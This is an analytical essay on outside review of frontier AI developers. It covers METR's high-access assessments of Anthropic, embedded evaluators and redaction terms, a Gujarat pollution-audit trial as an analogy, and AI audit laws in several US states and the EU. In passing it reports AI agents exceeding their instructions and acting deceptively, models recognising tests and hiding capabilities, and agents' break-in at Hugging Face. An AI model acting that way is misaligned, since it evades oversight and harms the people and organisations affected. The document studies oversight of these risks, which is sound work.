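The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. The omission still made the company look better than it should have. Even though METR could not publish the examples, its one-sentence statement about the direction of the error let outsiders correct for the omission, which they could not otherwise have done.

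Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism. The limitations listed in its risk report include that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude. Such a review may well catch errors in the argument, but it is weak evidence about whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

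### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

A month before METR's review appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and that outsiders should be able to confirm that they were doing so. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

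Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own documents were not enough because, however long they are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator can look for what the company omitted, which someone reading a finished risk report can't do.

Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for rivals. According to Nolan, the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Anthropic could still redact sensitive information, but Amodei set the condition that it could not redact a finding for being unfavourable.

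That condition is essential but hard for readers to enforce. A passage can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and the company only has to mention the first. The evaluators are the only outsiders who can judge whether the stated reason is the real one, so the condition is effective only to the extent that they are free to object in public.

Amodei takes banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But bank supervisors answer to the state, whereas evaluators at Anthropic are there at the company's invitation. Working beside the staff every day makes it easier to ask questions and notice problems, but evaluators may gradually adopt the company's assumptions about which risks matter.

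Access alone does not make a good review either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Embedded reviews are hard to repeat. If six people base a judgement on material that nobody else may see, a second team can't check whether it would have reached the same one.

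### The first results from inside Anthropic

Anthropic put the proposal into practice on 15 October, five weeks after the essay. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace in its offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic writes that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

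METR published two documents from a "high-access" assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

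The private report also contained a hedge that the public version omitted. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

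METR's wording is better. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a fair summary. It is also hard to see how including the missing hedge could have helped a competitor.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a harder test of the redaction terms. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

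Anthropic's reason is plausible. The best evidence of how fast a company is improving its models probably includes what it has discovered and how well it worked, which a rival would like to know. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement without being able to retrace it. The October review relied on a single document and appeared without redactions, while the November assessment relied on far more evidence, and the public could see much less of it. A reviewer with deeper access sees more confidential information, so its verdict may be better informed but have less published evidence to support it.

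METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they would not if Anthropic had simply asked METR to leave the material out.

A further safeguard is to let someone else read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Another option is to publish the redacted evidence a year or two later, when it would be less useful to rivals.

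Even people with full access could not settle every question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Its main finding was a judgement by a majority of the assessors, who considered it *likely* that, on *well-specified* tasks, the company's models were improving at roughly double the earlier pace. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) states without these qualifications that the company is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year.

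Embedded evaluators may be most useful for checking simpler facts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Customers can't tell from the company's products whether it has kept to that delay. An evaluator who can see what the company's computers are running could check and publish the answer in a sentence, without revealing anything about how the model works.

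### Access at other developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR look inside their companies for a pilot assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside their developers' control. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

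For the pilot, according to its June progress report, METR (2026) set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered public information about how well AI performs in real work, and the absence of evidence that should exist if the models were more capable. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, it rated real incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

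METR found that the depth of access let it put limits on the risk without some of the caveats in its earlier work. It now prefers periodic reviews of a whole company to reviews tied to each new model. With a fixed timetable, a developer can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its most capable model for internal use. The timetable may also spare reviewers a launch deadline that leaves them only a few days to work.

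OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing and its 2026 playbook mainly describe arrangements for testing particular models. These arrangements suit claims about what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions, but are less suited to a claim that risk is low across the whole company. For example, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was too little time to examine how OpenAI trained the model or to review every test the company had run on it.

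## Who pays the reviewer, and what the law requires

A reviewer with full access to a company may still write too favourable a report, especially if the company chose the reviewer and will decide whether to hire them again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

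### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor that each plant hires and pays. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one would have cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

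The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid it a flat $900 from a central pool, so the plant controlled neither the choice nor the fee. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

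Rechecking a fifth of the readings is enough to make cheating risky. If each reading is selected for rechecking independently, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limits. In rechecks at the same plants, 56 percent were, so about 29 percent of readings were false passes. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where the rechecks found only 19 percent. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

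The reform cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less certain than the one about reporting, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed a lot to it. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11, which is barely statistically significant, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

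The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

### What would carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A new Illinois law already charges large AI developers a share of the state's cost of administering it, and a similar fee could pay for reviews. Developers would still pay, but none could reward or punish a particular reviewer.

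Random assignment requires several reviewers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. Few organisations can assess a leading AI developer, and they specialise in different areas, such as biological weapons or autonomous agents. A public body could choose at random among the qualified reviewers in each speciality. If a speciality had only one, the body could at least make the appointment itself, which would stop the developer from seeking out a lenient reviewer.

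Rechecks would work well for numerical claims, because a second team could rerun a benchmark, regrade a sample of answers or recount the trials in a log. They would work less well for a judgement that risk is low, because honest teams can disagree about the same evidence, or agree because they made the same mistake.

Paying reviewers for accuracy could even do harm when their product is a judgement. A second visit to a factory quickly gives a good idea of the right answer, but a second review of an AI model may only add another opinion. If a regulator paid AI reviewers for matching a second team's verdict, they would earn the most by guessing what that team would write, and a reviewer who reported a danger everyone else had missed would lose money. Pay could instead depend on the accuracy of forecasts that can soon be checked, such as how often a model will misbehave in its first month of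 use.

AI reviews would also share a weakness of the Gujarat system. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. A model that detects a test creates the same problem, and changing who pays the reviewer does not solve it.

### Who chooses and pays AI reviewers

Developers mostly choose their own reviewers. METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access, which gives it some reason not to offend them. The taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute is closer to Gujarat's central pool, but it also relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

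Paid review is becoming more common. Anthropic's outside evaluators now include Accenture, a consulting firm. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to buy an audit every year. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. This is a sensible rule, but an auditor also wants to be hired again next year. Suppose a lenient auditor has a 95 percent chance of keeping a client each year and a strict one has a 75 percent chance. The lenient auditor can expect 20 years of fees and the strict one four, even though no single payment depends on the result.

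Finance provides some evidence that this incentive affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Some critics worry more about reviewers' outlook than their income. Much of the field of AI safety grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The critics think evaluators with roots in the movement are too close to one another and to Anthropic, where some staff and early investors have had ties to it. Reviewers who share the movement's outlook might overrate the dangers it worries about most, or trust a company too much because they know and like its staff.

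METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report even while agreeing with its conclusion, so its review doesn't look like simple favouritism. But readers shouldn't have to judge a reviewer's independence by how harsh it sounds. A better safeguard would be to give the same evidence to a second team from a different background, such as aviation safety or financial auditing, and publish both verdicts.

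### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

A review is of limited use if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and independent evaluators. Stephen Casper and three co-authors extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. They counted a company as responding if it publicly described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding.

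Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) had no such response. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86 percent figure may include flaws that developers fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so the share of problems they ignored could be lower. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share they left alone would be 43 percent. But outsiders can't tell which problems were quietly fixed, and the study's narrower conclusion, that there is little public evidence of consistent responses, seems right.

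Plants in Gujarat had a clear reason to respond to honest audits, because in the year before the trial the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of roughly one plant in ten. Few of the AI evaluators in the Belfer study were backed by a regulator like that, so better reports alone are unlikely to change companies' behaviour as much.

### Duties to publish, and not to mislead

Laws on advanced AI can require a developer to publish information, forbid it from misleading people, or require it to give access to outside reviewers. Most of the laws in force in December 2026 focus on publication.

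California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and report on that risk when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

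An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outsiders to assess risk.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is fair, because without it a developer could break the law through an honest mistake about a very uncertain risk. But it also makes the rule hard to enforce from outside. To show that a "low risk" rating broke the law, the state would need evidence of what the developer knew when it published the rating, and most of that evidence is in the developer's own files.

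New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation.

These state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Their rules on risk reports therefore don't cover most of the figures in a system card. A developer that exaggerated a benchmark score or understated how often its model invents facts would usually risk breaking ordinary consumer law instead.

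Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them, with extra duties for the most capable models. The EU's code of practice, published a month earlier, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, though Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

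The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

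### Duties to admit reviewers

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to hire an outside auditor every year starts on 1 January 2028 and applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

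Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's audit requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require auditors to read this material on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

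The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. That question is fairly clear, and an auditor with access to the records should be able to answer it. But a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must open by 1 January 2029, and that from then on auditors must register before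 carrying out the audits it covers. The laws regulate who may perform audits that other state laws require, and SB 53 does not require one. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* points out that the two laws do not yet subject any model to an audit.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger review. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verifiers. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and undergo an audit every six months. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any significant limit on what it saw. The lead auditor would have to certify that the report "does not omit any material information".

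The draft also contains rough equivalents of two parts of the Gujarat reform. The Center's director could recheck an audit by ordering another one to reproduce its findings. The director would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to limit catastrophic risk acceptably, so verifiers would lose business by being too lenient. But the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to use.

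Reviewers would have a much harder task under the draft than under Illinois's law. Besides checking compliance, they would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no agreed way to measure either the risk or the benefits, so two competent reviewers could easily disagree, and a developer could look for the one whose view suited it better.

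| Law or draft | In force | Outside review of large developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developer describes any it uses | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developer describes any it uses | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
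| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Commission may test models or appoint experts | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Not law | Audit every six months by a licensed verifier | $1 million a day for breaking the transparency rules |

Obernolte followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for independent audits and incident reports, partly to avoid differing state rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

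The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. According to ML Strategies, it directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes reports that the administration was also considering an independent regulator to vet models.

### False accuracy claims under consumer law

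The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a false accuracy claim without an AI-specific law. Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed that the tool was more than 98 percent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). According to the National Law Review, independent testing found that it was right only 53 percent of the time on general-purpose text.

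The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing, although Workado had advertised it for blog posts and other everyday text. The 98 percent claim therefore failed on scope, a basic part of any testable claim, because a tool that is accurate on student essays can be almost useless on marketing emails.

In August 2025, the FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order, which bars Workado from claiming that such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. No fine appears in the FTC's summary of the order.

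The order usefully puts the burden of proof on Workado, which must have evidence for a new claim before making it, so an outsider doesn't have to show that the claim is false. Texas similarly required Pieces Technologies to explain its advertised error rates or have an outsider substantiate them. But regulators usually impose such terms only after customers have relied on a claim. What counts as adequate evidence is also unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) expects companies to need information about how they trained and tested the model.

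Workado's claim was also unusually easy to check. A customer could have tested the tool on 30 ordinary texts of known origin, and it would have made about 14 mistakes on average. If the tool had been 98 percent accurate, the chance of four or more mistakes would have been well under 1 percent.

In a larger case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards, and of causing an attack that it should have foreseen. The central allegation is therefore about how OpenAI ran its systems, and the state could win without showing that any number in a system card was wrong. The case may still help people check OpenAI's claims, because parties to a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents from each other.

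### The case against mandatory review

A badly designed review can be worse than none if it gives a company a certificate it doesn't deserve. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, supports the general idea but warns that a poor system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

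Illinois could repeat this mistake. Customers may read a report that a developer has "substantially complied" as a finding that its models are safe, when the auditor has mostly checked whether the developer followed its own plan. It would help if each report stated clearly at the top what the auditor did not assess.

Opponents also worry about cost and duplication. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California's laws would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. If several states required different audits of the same safety framework, developers would pay repeatedly for much the same information. Illinois can reduce duplication by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule. OpenAI supported both California laws, which suggests that it does not consider the burden excessive, though a large company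 can absorb costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

Delay is a serious objection to any system that requires approval before a model is released. It applies less to the reviews in Illinois and the federal draft, which follow a timetable and don't hold up launches. But developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a yearly audit may describe a model that few people still use.

The shortage of qualified reviewers is the strongest objection. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to reduce the number of eligible reviewers considerably, because traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or formal independence. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that private companies control much of the data and computing power that an audit needs. Many of the best-qualified people also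 work for the developers, and a reviewer who hopes to be hired by a developer has another reason to be lenient.

Legally requiring developers to buy audits would attract more people to the work, but they might not do it well. In Gujarat, a court order created a market for pollution audits, and competition pushed the price below the cost of taking the measurements. A government that requires AI audits before there are enough competent auditors could get the same result. It could start with the few largest developers, pay reviewers enough to do the work, and recheck a sample of their findings from the first year.
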